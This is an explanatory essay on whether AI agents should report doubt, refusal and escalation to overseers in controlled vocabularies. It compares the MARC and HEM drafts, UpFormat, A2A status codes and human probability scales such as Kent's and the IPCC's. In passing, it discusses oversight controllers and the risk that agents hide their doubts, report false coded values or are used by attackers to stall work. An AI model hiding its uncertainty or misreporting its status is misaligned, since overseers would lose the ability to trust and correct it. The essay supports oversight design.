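# Should AI systems report uncertainty and escalation to overseers in fixed controlled vocabularies?

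## What a controlled vocabulary for AI reports is

A controlled vocabulary is a closed list of terms, each with one published meaning, from which a writer has to choose. Museums and libraries rely on such lists. Getty's *Introduction to Controlled Vocabularies*, a handbook for people who catalogue art, gives the example of two cataloguers who might call the same church window a "rose window" and a "Catherine wheel". Unless somebody has settled which term to use, anyone who searches for one will miss the record that uses the other. The same problem arises wherever many reports have to reach readers who did not write them.

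AI systems now write many reports telling the people they work for that they are unsure of a result, have declined a step or need a person to decide. They usually write these in free text, meaning wording they choose themselves, but they could pick from a fixed set of terms instead. Whether that would help the people in charge depends on how much trouble vague wording causes them and how much a fixed set would leave out.

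### Agents and overseers

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. A system that looks up an order and pays the refund is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that only explains the refund policy. Agents gather context, take an action, observe the outcome and repeat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what separates an agent from a scripted workflow or a single prompt.

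The overseer is the person, or the monitoring system acting for a person, who reads the agent's reports and can stop or redirect it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but in everyday use nobody appoints an overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the job mostly falls to the user, who is also trying to do their own work. A report may also have to make sense to a program before any person sees it. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a setting that sends approval requests to a second agent, which decides and returns its reasons.

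Overseers see only a small part of what an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and calls for mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to have reached the same view independently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users still watched the agent, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These figures come from one product in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents have become much more capable since, which, if anything, makes overseers depend more on what the agents report.

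### Doubt, refusal and escalation

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old system to a new one, and the two systems list different owners for 312 accounts. The agent could merge each pair of records under one of the two names. A technician could restore the originals until the nightly backup runs and overwrites the last good copy. After that, nobody could undo the merge.

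The agent might send any of three kinds of message about this. It might express doubt by giving a result and saying how sure it is ("this account probably belongs to the daughter, not the father"). It might refuse, declining a step because a rule or value forbids it, whether or not the agent could carry it out. A company rule against changing the legal owner of an account would produce a refusal even if the right owner were obvious. Or it might escalate by handing the decision to an overseer, usually pausing the work until an answer comes. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this pause an "assistance gate", where the system withholds its next step until it gets clarification, confirmation or further input.

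A fourth concept is abstention, in which an agent declines to answer or act and doesn't hand the decision to anyone. An agent that skips the 312 accounts and finishes the rest has abstained; if it also asks what to do about them, it has escalated. The database looks the same that evening either way, but a person knows there is something left to decide only if the agent escalated.

Researchers do not always draw these lines. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a spectrum that takes in expressions of uncertainty as well. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, keep the broad word but sort the cases by cause, with examples that show why the cause matters:

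- The question is ambiguous. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one answer until someone adds a year.
- The model lacks the knowledge. Nobody wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the researchers' example is fictional.
- The request conflicts with human values, as with a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

A model could respond to all three with "I can't help with that", but the reader would need to do something different each time: supply the year, look elsewhere, or drop the request.

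The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model internally separates the three causes for declining. For each cause, Itai and colleagues took 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the part that should make a model decline, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. Adding this difference, called a "direction", to the activations made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. But adding the direction for one cause also changed how often the model declined for the others. The main test used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a shared component does not prove that a model cannot tell the causes apart. Still, designers who want a separate code for each cause would have to check whether the model's underlying behaviour supports that distinction, because it may not.

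### Fixed terms, fixed fields and fixed rules

People who propose "structured reporting" for AI systems may mean any of three things, and a system can have each without the others.

The vocabulary itself is a closed list of fixed terms, each with one published meaning. The terms don't require a standard form, so an analyst can write ordinary paragraphs and still use "likely" only as a published scale defines it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that medicine and intelligence analysis have standard usages of this sort.

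Fixed fields are slots in a set order in a report, each of which may hold a controlled term or free text. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a free-text refusal field added to the company's programming interface, which lets a developer's software detect a refusal by checking whether the field is filled. A field can also restrict the form of an entry without restricting the words, as when a date field accepts only numbers. Getty calls this controlled format and distinguishes it from controlled vocabulary. The count of 312 accounts would go in a controlled-format field.

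Fixed rules determine when a report must go out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one in a single line:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Under the formula, the agent hands over the decision if its chance of success falls below a confidence threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. The formula doesn't specify how to word the message. Many rules are looser. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines "skills", files of written instructions for agents, for passages that govern whether, when or how human oversight applies. A passage counts if deleting it would change how much control a human has. "Ask before you delete anything" counts, even though it is plain prose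 with no fixed terms or fields.

Working systems mix fixed terms with free text, sometimes awkwardly. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when an automatic filter cuts off a response from Claude, the developer's software receives the fixed value "refusal", a category code such as "cyber", and a free-text explanation. When the model itself declines, the software receives an ordinary text reply. A program that counts refusals by the fixed value will therefore miss the ones written by the model, even though the person who made the request would consider both to be refusals.

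### Two reports on the same 312 accounts

Suppose the agent in the records example sends this at the end of the afternoon:

> The migration is going well. There may be issues with a few accounts.

The overseer can decide little from this message except whether to ask for more. "A few" might mean three accounts, and "issues" might mean misspelt street names. "May be" leaves it unclear whether the agent has found a problem or only suspects one. The overseer cannot tell whether the agent has stopped or is now merging the records, and nothing in the message suggests that the evening backup matters. An overseer with forty other messages waiting might reasonably move on to the next one.

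Now suppose it sends a coded report (the codes are only for illustration):

```
TYPE:             ESCALATION
REASON:           CONFLICTING-RECORDS
ITEMS AFFECTED:   312 accounts
STATUS:           PAUSED
CAN UNDO UNTIL:   tonight's backup
DECISION NEEDED:  MERGE / SKIP / HOLD
```

The overseer can immediately keep the merge on hold, ask a technician to delay the backup, or find a colleague who knows the customers. But they cannot choose the owners. The report doesn't show whether the 312 conflicts have separate causes or one shared cause (for example, the company bought a competitor and only the new system has the change). It also omits how the agent looked for conflicts, so the overseer cannot judge how many the agent missed.

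This comparison is a bit unfair, because nearly anything beats the first message. The agent could have written: "I have paused the merge of 312 accounts because the two systems name different owners. After tonight's backup we cannot undo a merge. Should I merge, skip or hold them?" That has every fact in the coded version and is more pleasant to read. A coded report can also be useless if, for instance, the reason is OTHER and the number is missing. So the argument for a fixed format has to rest on what it guarantees across thousands of reports, including careless ones. Even then, the vocabulary provides only part of the benefit. The report includes the figure 312 because the format has a required field for the count, and the agent paused because a rule required it. The fixed terms supply the type, the reason, the status and the choices on offer. A company could get a fair amount of the benefit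 from good fields and good rules while leaving the wording free.

### For and against fixed terms

The main advantage of fixed terms is that each has one meaning. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood the ordinary word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A published definition removes that spread, provided readers have learned it. Fixed terms are also easy to count. To find out why Claude Code stops work, Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns after the fact. Offering a choice between approaches accounted for 35% of the stops, clarifying a vague request for 13% and seeking approval before an action for 11%. If the agent had picked a reason code each time it stopped, a simple tally would have been enough. Programs can read the codes too, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that restricts a model's reply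 to a developer's schema, so that no value outside the list can appear. Finally, a code is hard to overlook. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives as a technically successful response, which monitoring built only on error rates will miss, and advises them to track refusals separately. Draft standards have begun to treat abstention the same way. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) want readers to be able to distinguish abstention from silence, a timeout or a failure.

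However, a closed list loses detail that sometimes matters. In art cataloguing, "probably 1711" and "1711" are different claims. Getty tells cataloguers to keep a free-text date for human readers beside the coded earliest and latest years, because scholarship that hides its uncertainty misleads. Ulmer and colleagues go further and argue that machines should imitate the way people express doubt. A list can also leave out reasons. The agent with 312 disputed accounts has conflicting evidence and may also lack the authority to reassign an owner, but if the form allows only one reason, the other is missing from the message and from every later count. Both people and machines can also start using codes mechanically. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", where users stop paying attention to what they approve, and a stream of identical-looking forms could plausibly make that worse.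 Agents can report a value that is on the list but false, and a schema cannot prevent that.

### Calibration

A standard way to test whether statements of likelihood are truthful is to compare them with what happened. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% should prove true. Formally, if $\hat{p}$ is the stated probability and $\hat{y}$ is the answer, calibration means that $P(\hat{y} \text{ is correct} \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}$ for every value of $\hat{p}$ the system uses.

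Suppose the agent names a probable owner for 200 of the 312 accounts and gives each guess an 80% chance of being right. Staff then call all 200 customers. If about 160 guesses were right, the agent was calibrated on this batch. If only 120 (60%) were right, it was overconfident. If 190 were right, it was underconfident, and staff spent most of their time confirming correct guesses. The same check works for a word if the word has a published probability range. "There may be issues" has no such range, so no record of outcomes could show it to be wrong.

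Calibration describes a batch of claims, so it doesn't show whether any one guess is right. An agent can also be calibrated and unhelpful. Suppose the newer system has the right owner in 80% of the disputed accounts, and the agent always picks the newer name and reports 80% confidence. Its figures would be calibrated, but an overseer with time for only forty phone calls would not know which forty to make.

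## Choosing the categories for doubt, refusal and escalation

Suppose the agent gives its guess at one account's owner a calibrated 30% chance of being right. The overseer knows not to rely on the guess, but can't tell from "30%" or "low confidence" what to do instead, because that depends on why the agent is unsure. If the signed contract is in an archive, someone should open the archive. If the instructions never explained how to treat joint accounts, the overseer should explain it now. If the contract is handwritten and the agent can't read it, a person should read it.

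One test for any proposed list of codes is whether the overseer would respond differently to each one. If two codes would get the same response, a single code is enough and leaves less to learn.

Two proposals try to write such codes down. *MARC* (2026), by the pseudonymous author c4tz, lists the reasons a system might be unsure and the actions it might take (it is unrelated to the library cataloguing format). Sato's *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes when outside software should stop an agent and wait for a person.

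MARC and HEM are more useful as worked examples than as rules to follow, because neither is an adopted standard. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. In June, the IETF's page for Sato's HEM draft listed it as an individual submission with no route to publication. Version 02 of MARC expired on 4 November 2026, and version 07 of HEM runs until 5 March 2027. The HEM text is still unsettled. Version 05 had a placeholder where the rules for a paused agent should have been, and Sato restored them in version 06. In another draft, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (2026), Wu and colleagues are still describing the problem of how people can watch, correct and stop agents.

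### Five sources and seven actions

Every MARC record names one main source of uncertainty from a list of five. The examples below come from the records migration, not from the draft.

| Source | Example | Action to consider first |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguity | The instructions don't explain how to treat joint accounts | CLARIFY |
| missing_evidence | The signed contract is in an archive the agent hasn't searched | RETRIEVE |
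| capability_limit | The agent can't reliably read a handwritten contract | TOOL if one would help, otherwise ABSTAIN or ESCALATE |
| evidence_conflict | The two systems name different owners | RETRIEVE, TOOL or ESCALATE |
| safety | A company rule bars the agent from changing a legal owner | Whatever the rule requires |

c4tz concedes that the last source, a safety rule, is a constraint and not really a kind of doubt, and that it is on the list for convenience.

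The system then picks one of seven actions: ANSWER, CLARIFY (ask the user a question), RETRIEVE (fetch evidence), TOOL (use another tool, such as a calculator), DELIBERATE (spend more computation on the problem), ABSTAIN or ESCALATE. After fetching evidence, using a tool or deliberating, it assesses the request again, so designers should limit the number of rounds. A separate field records which source of help would work best: the user, retrieval, a tool, a human or none.

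MARC also suggests an order for these choices. The system applies any safety rule first, then asks about ambiguity that blocks the task, then deals with conflicting or missing evidence, and then with its own limits. It should answer only when no other step would improve reliability enough to justify taking it.

The draft's sample records show why a confidence label is not enough on its own. Three of them are labelled "low". In one, the request is unclear, so the system asks for the jurisdiction and tax year. In another, the system lacks evidence and goes to look for it. In the third, a high-risk task is beyond the system's ability, so it asks for a qualified reviewer. An overseer who saw only the label could not tell whether the system needed a reply from the user, an expert, or no help at all.

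MARC partly addresses the complaint that a form with one reason hides the others. The full record scores all five sources from 0 to 1 and can name a secondary source, but the shorter version for users keeps only the main one. In the draft's example, a user asks whether a tax deduction is allowed, and the system scores ambiguity at 0.86 and missing evidence at 0.63. The user sees only "ambiguity", so they might reasonably expect an answer once they supply the jurisdiction, even though the system may still have to look up the law.

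### What the confidence applies to

MARC divides confidence into two estimates. Before answering, the system estimates whether it can handle the request reliably with the resources it has. If it then answers, it separately estimates the chance that the answer is right. c4tz justifies this split by citing research suggesting that a model's confidence can shift once it has committed to an answer or can see its own earlier output.

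The two figures can also differ for ordinary reasons. An agent that has matched thousands of customer names might rate its chances of a correct match at 0.9 before it looks at an account, then find a father and daughter with the same name and address and rate its answer at 0.5. The overseer needs the first figure to decide whether to give the agent another batch, and the second to decide what to do about that account.

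Another field, `confidence_target`, identifies what the confidence label describes, and it is probably the most useful idea in the draft. If a screen shows "ESCALATE, confidence: low", an overseer could easily think the agent doubts its decision to escalate. In MARC, the label would normally mean that a direct answer is unsuitable, which is a reason to take the escalation seriously. But a company may apply the label to the chosen action instead, and then the same situation would appear as "ESCALATE, confidence: high". Two opposite labels would mean roughly the same thing, so designers should always make clear what the label applies to when they show it.

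Without the numerical scores, a MARC record for the 312 accounts might look like this:

```
primary_source:         evidence_conflict
secondary_source:       missing_evidence
remediability:          human
selected_action:        ESCALATE
confidence_band:        low
confidence_target:      direct_answer_suitability
recommended_next_step:  name the owner of each account
```

The overseer learns the cause and the kind of help the agent needs. But MARC has no field for the number of accounts, whether the agent has stopped, or tonight's backup. The agent could put these in the recommended next step, a free-text field limited to 280 characters in the sample schema, but a careless agent would leave them out. MARC is designed mainly for answering questions and leaves running the task to other software.

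### HEM's triggers and paused state

HEM covers what happens to the work while everyone waits. In Sato's design, the agent submits each proposed change to a controller, a separate program that checks it against written policy. The controller, which the agent can't switch off, can make the change, deny it or wait for a person.

Sato defines ten triggers for involving a person:

- A policy requires human approval for the action.
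- The agent asks for a human decision.
- A record enters a state, or a number crosses a limit, that the designers chose to monitor.
- The wider project that the agent is working on is no longer active.
- The laws of two jurisdictions conflict.
- The agent comes across evidence of an extreme harm.
- The agent comes across evidence of illegal activity.
- The work will probably exceed its budget, has used most of it (80% by default), or has used all of it. These count as three triggers.

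MARC lists sources of uncertainty, while most of HEM's triggers are events that need a person whether or not the agent is unsure.

Most triggers put the agent's session into a state called HEM_PENDING. The controller rejects every change the agent submits, including changes that policy would normally allow, until an authorised person picks from a fixed list of decisions or time runs out. The agent can still read records and make plans. Designers must choose in advance what happens if nobody replies, such as trying the next person on a list or keeping the work suspended. Some triggers are milder, such as the 80% budget warning, which lets the agent carry on to the next planned stopping point.

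How much work stops depends on what the designers treat as a single object. If each account is its own object, the agent could hold the 312 disputed accounts and finish the others, whereas if the whole database is one object, those disputes would stop the entire migration.

The controller sits outside the agent because a model may be badly calibrated, or someone may have prompted or trained it to hide its doubts. Sato therefore forbids designers from making the pause depend on the agent's stated confidence for triggers covering harm, lawbreaking and budgets. If the controller steps in when the agent has declared no doubt, it logs the mismatch. Repeated mismatches are a reason to review the agent's calibration.

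This works better for budgets than for crimes, because a program can count spending without the model's help. Evidence of lawbreaking is graded SUSPICIOUS, PROBABLE or EVIDENT, and the grade determines who is told and what has to stop. But Sato lists how the controller should grade evidence as an open issue. If a model does the grading, the trigger still depends on a model's judgement.

HEM also shows how quickly a list can grow. Version 05 added ten "interaction classes" to the ten triggers, and some of them overlap. An agent with low confidence about an important action could send the overseer two codes for the same doubt: a request for clarification (HEM-PRE-1) and a declaration that the task is near the limit of its competence (HEM-LIM-1).

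Pausing also gives an attacker an easy way to stall the system. Sato requires controllers to limit how often an agent can escalate. This is sensible, but an agent with good reason to be unsure about many things could reach the limit too.

### Status codes in UpFormat, A2A and model APIs

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, has a much shorter list. *From Black Box to Data Contract* (Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich, November 2025) describes the company's message format, UpFormat, which has six states: submitted, waiting, completed, failed, needsHumanDecision and followup.

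UpFormat uses fixed labels because programs have trouble interpreting an agent's prose. "I think this might need escalation" could mean that the agent is blocked, "I'd suggest considering escalation" could be an optional suggestion, and "I've completed this, should I escalate?" comes from an agent that has finished. Developers often ask a second language model to interpret such messages, and it may get them wrong. UpFormat uses needsHumanDecision for a blocked agent and followup for an optional choice. In a hiring example, the system lets a person choose which candidates to invite and invites the top two if nobody replies.

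In UpFormat, the model fills in fields, such as whether it can proceed and how confident it is, and ordinary code converts these into a state. In one example, a search agent reports that it can proceed, with a confidence of 0.45. The code sends the task to a person anyway, because the confidence is below the cut-off of 0.5.

Rajagopal and colleagues say that applying a cut-off in code ensures consistent routing, but their own example suggests otherwise. They note that the same prompt could produce a score of 0.45 on one run and 0.52 on the next, which are on opposite sides of the cut-off. The code applies the same rule each time, but the overseer would see the task only on some runs. They leave an empirical comparison with other systems to future work.

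Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents pass tasks to one another, has status codes too. Docs.rs' *Enum TaskState*, the documentation for a software library that supports A2A, lists nine: submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, authentication required and unknown. Nobody can resume a task once it is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Google Cloud defines "rejected" as the agent's decision not to perform a task, which separates it from failure. Google specifies "authentication required" for an agent that needs further credentials, for example to use another system on someone's behalf.

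These codes show where a task stands but not why. "Input required" could mean that the instructions are vague, the records conflict or a signature is missing. The model APIs offer even less detail. OpenAI's refusal field and Anthropic's fixed value "refusal" show that a request was refused, but not what an agent would need to continue.

### Cannot, may not, will not and do not know

People use "refusal" loosely for at least four situations. Here, only "may not" and "will not" count as refusals, because in both a rule or value prevents the action. All four situations can come up in the records migration, and each needs a different reply.

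- Do not know: the two systems name different owners, and the agent has found nothing to settle it. The overseer should supply evidence or accept a guess.
- Cannot: a scanned contract would settle it, but the agent can't read the handwriting. More evidence of the same kind won't help. The overseer should ask a person to read it or give the agent a better tool.
- May not: the agent has read the contract and knows the owner, but only an account manager can approve the change. The agent needs a yes or no from the right person.
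- Will not: a user tells the agent to put a dead customer's account in an employee's name. The agent shouldn't ask for approval, because no approval would make this acceptable. The overseer should stop the request and probably find out who made it.

The table gives the nearest code for each case in the four systems.

| Case | MARC | HEM | UpFormat | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not know | evidence_conflict, ESCALATE | Agent asks for a human decision | needsHumanDecision | input required |
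| Cannot | capability_limit, ESCALATE | Limitation declaration | failed | failed |
| May not | safety, ESCALATE | Policy requires approval | needsHumanDecision | input required |
| Will not | safety, ABSTAIN | Denial, with no approval request | failed | rejected |

UpFormat does worst here because it counts both unreadable handwriting and attempted fraud as "failed" tasks. A2A separates those two but combines missing evidence with missing permission. MARC gives "may not" and "will not" the same source, so the reader has to look at the action to tell them apart. HEM separates all four, but needs a long list to do so. It also has a firm version of "will not" for some prohibited actions, such as manipulating people, which Sato does not let humans approve.

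Choosing the wrong code can lead staff to respond wrongly. If the agent reports the employee's-name request as "may not", the request will go to an approval queue, where someone in a hurry might approve it. If the agent reports a missing signature as "will not", staff may abandon a change that an account manager would have approved in a minute.

Leaving this choice entirely to the model would be risky because the results from Itai and colleagues suggest it may not distinguish between its reasons for declining. Software can supply some of the codes. For example, a permission system already records who can approve a change, so the "may not" code doesn't have to rely on the agent's self-report.

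"Cannot" and "do not know" overlap and are harder to check from outside. Under MARC, inaccessible evidence counts as missing, so an unreadable contract could arguably go under either missing_evidence or capability_limit. The draft's rule is to name the source that matters most to the choice of action. Here that is capability_limit, because fetching another copy of the same scan would not help.

Designers can keep these distinctions by using two short lists instead of one as long as HEM's. The first would give the reason, either one of the four above or unclear instructions. The second would give the work's status, perhaps paused, continuing, finished or abandoned. These nine terms would cover twenty combinations, and an overseer could learn them in a few minutes.

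### When there is no doubt to report

A list of reasons must also cover the most common case, in which nothing is wrong. MARC handles this badly because every record must name a source of uncertainty, even if there is hardly any, and "none" is not allowed. One of the draft's test cases has a score of zero for all five sources and 0.90 confidence in the answer, but it is invalid because it gives "none" as the source. A valid record in the same set names missing_evidence, with a score of only 0.10.

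The ban stops an agent from claiming to have no doubt. But an agent that completes 10,000 routine merges must then attach a source of doubt to each. If it picks missing_evidence, a search for accounts that lack evidence will return all 10,000, mixed in with the few that matter. The draft allows private extra fields for such cases, but other systems can ignore them.

HL7 (2016), a code list from the organisation that publishes standards for exchanging health records, has a better solution. It includes a code for entries "stated with no assertion of uncertainty", with a note that such entries are the normal kind and can still contain errors. This lets the writer report having no particular doubt without claiming to be certain.

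### One label with several meanings

MARC's confidence labels have a different weakness. Everyone must use "low", "medium" and "high", but each deployment sets its own ranges for them. The ranges must not overlap, and a deployment that claims to follow MARC has to document them. One company could use "high" for anything above 75%, and another only above 95%. An overseer would see the same label from both, but even if both agents are calibrated, the first could get nearly 25 of every 100 accounts labelled "high" wrong on average, and the second fewer than 5.

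MARC lets each deployment set its own threshold for "high", and c4tz warns receiving systems not to assume that another deployment's "high" means the same as their own. A record can name the calibration method behind its label, but it doesn't have to. There is a decent argument for this flexibility, since 80% confidence may be enough for sorting old newsletters and far too low for changing the owner of an account. But if "high" can mean something different in each deployment, that defeats the purpose of a controlled vocabulary. Companies that want to keep their own thresholds could at least require the agent to send those thresholds with the label.

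## Expressing likelihood in words, numbers or both

Intelligence analysts struggled with labels that mean different things to different readers long before AI agents existed. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed on the phrase.

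### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent proposed a remedy in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He and a colleague, Max Foster, first picked eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up, because their evidence could not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers instead and defined five grades.

| Term | Chance |
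|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The table has no term for a 15% chance, which falls between the bottom two grades. But it would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, because nobody could have used the same term for both 20% and 80%.

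Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it. He called the ones who argued back "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet told him that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases like "may well" and "distinctly possible", so they could hint at odds when the evidence couldn't support a definite term. Kent thought this was fudging. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

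In practice, accepted synonyms also kept multiplying, and nobody was going to tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was not on the list. According to a later CIA introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

A schema could hold AI agents to a fixed vocabulary by blocking any term that isn't on the list, but it can't ensure that readers interpret the listed terms as defined.

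### Three official scales

Several large organisations have since adopted tables like Kent's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses the seven terms in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. NATO's 2016 scale, reproduced in Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), has five terms.

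| IPCC | ICD 203 | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: more than 90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: less than 10% |
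| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | |

A 58% chance is "likely" on the US intelligence community's scale, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An overseer who reads reports from systems built on two of these scales would have to remember which system uses which scale.

The IPCC's bands overlap on purpose. "Likely" means at least 66%, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". This suits a scientist who can establish only a minimum probability. However, few readers would guess that the bands overlap, because in ordinary speech someone who says "likely" usually means that "very likely" would be too strong. ICD 203's bands overlap only where they meet, so exactly 80% could take either of two terms. ICD 203 also allows a second set of words, such as "probable" for "likely", but strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets.

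Even in the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information give a probability range or a full distribution instead of likelihood terms.

### Do readers follow the tables?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's scale on 223 people from a university community in Illinois. Each person read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report, such as one on whether heat waves would very likely become more frequent. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors intended and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group got no help with the terms. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

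When readers saw the terms without their official ranges, 53% of their best estimates fell outside those ranges. Printing the range beside each term cut this to 41%. A quarter of readers took "very likely", which officially means over 90%, to mean less than 70%. Readers interpreted the negative terms even less accurately. Without printed ranges, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. With ranges, the medians were 24% and 17%. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion, because three of the six with negative terms also contained a "not" ("very unlikely that... will not continue").

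Budescu and three colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 across 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Everyone could consult the table, and half the design added the range to the sentence itself. In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the ranges improved agreement with the official bands and made interpretations more alike across languages, which would matter to a company with overseers in several countries.

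One explanation for these poor results is that the IPCC's overlapping bands are confusing. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, therefore used ICD 203, whose bands don't overlap. They gave 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: the term alone, the term with a link to the table, the term with its range shown when the reader hovered over the term, or the term with its range in brackets.

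Their main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one. If $L_r$ and $U_r$ are the reader's lower and upper limits, and $L_s$ and $U_s$ are the scale's, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_r,U_s)-\max(L_r,L_s)}{\max(U_r,U_s)-\min(L_r,L_s)}\times 100$$

If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the overlap is about 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw the term alone and 66% when the official range appeared beside it in brackets. Providing the range through a link or hover text barely helped.

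Unlike these experiments, Mandel and Irwin's tested numeric ranges without the words. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States the NATO scale, then gave each person a single forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" (or "unlikely") that half would survive, some read the word plus its range, and some read only the range. Other versions forecast that half would die, which made no clear difference to how people interpreted the odds.

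The table below compares the results. A best estimate counts as correct if it falls inside the official band.

| Format | Average overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Correct best estimates (Wintle and colleagues) | Correct best estimates (Mandel and Irwin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% | not tested |
| Word, with access to a table | 39% | 64% | 40% |
| Word, with range on hover | 40% | 65% | not tested |
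| Word and range together | 66% | 82% | 69% |
| Range alone | not tested | not tested | 69% |

Both experiments favour printing the range. In Mandel and Irwin's, adding the word to the range made no difference either way.

Among the people who saw only a word, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%, a surprising result for two words with opposite meanings. I would be a little wary of designing a scale around it, because the forecast concerned "half" of the civilians and that wording could have led people to think of 50%.

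People who saw a range and people who saw only a word all read about "half" of the civilians, but no more than 9% of the range group answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 37% of the word-only group.

### Why a published table does so little

The simplest reason is that many people don't open the table. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, only 47% of those with a link to it ever clicked, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. Readers already have a meaning for "likely", so they see no need to look it up, and nothing warns them that their meaning is the wrong one. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication". Readers who meet an unfamiliar term such as HEM_PENDING, by contrast, know that they don't know what it means.

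Opening the table doesn't help much either. Among people who used the link at least once, the overlap rose only to 44%. Mandel and Irwin found that even people who reviewed the NATO table just before answering did worse than those who saw the range in the sentence itself. Deleting the numbers from the table made no significant difference to best estimates.

Official bands can conflict with ordinary usage. Most people don't reserve "very likely" for chances above 90%. Budescu reports that bands based on how Americans said they used the terms matched about 40% of the readings by British and Australian samples, while the IPCC's own bands matched 26%. Better cut-offs can therefore help, but most readings still fell outside the bands.

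Some readers may not connect the words with numbers at all. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 11% of those who saw only a word answered 50% and gave almost the same figure for the lowest and highest values. They were no worse with numbers than the other participants.

A printed range works better because the reader doesn't have to look anything up, remember it or override a habit. These experiments may partly test copying, since people who see "60% to 90%" can simply repeat it. They also did not measure whether people made better decisions. But an overseer can copy the range from the page too, which is better than inventing a wrong number. About three in ten people who saw the NATO range still gave a best estimate outside it.

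### Words that cause particular trouble

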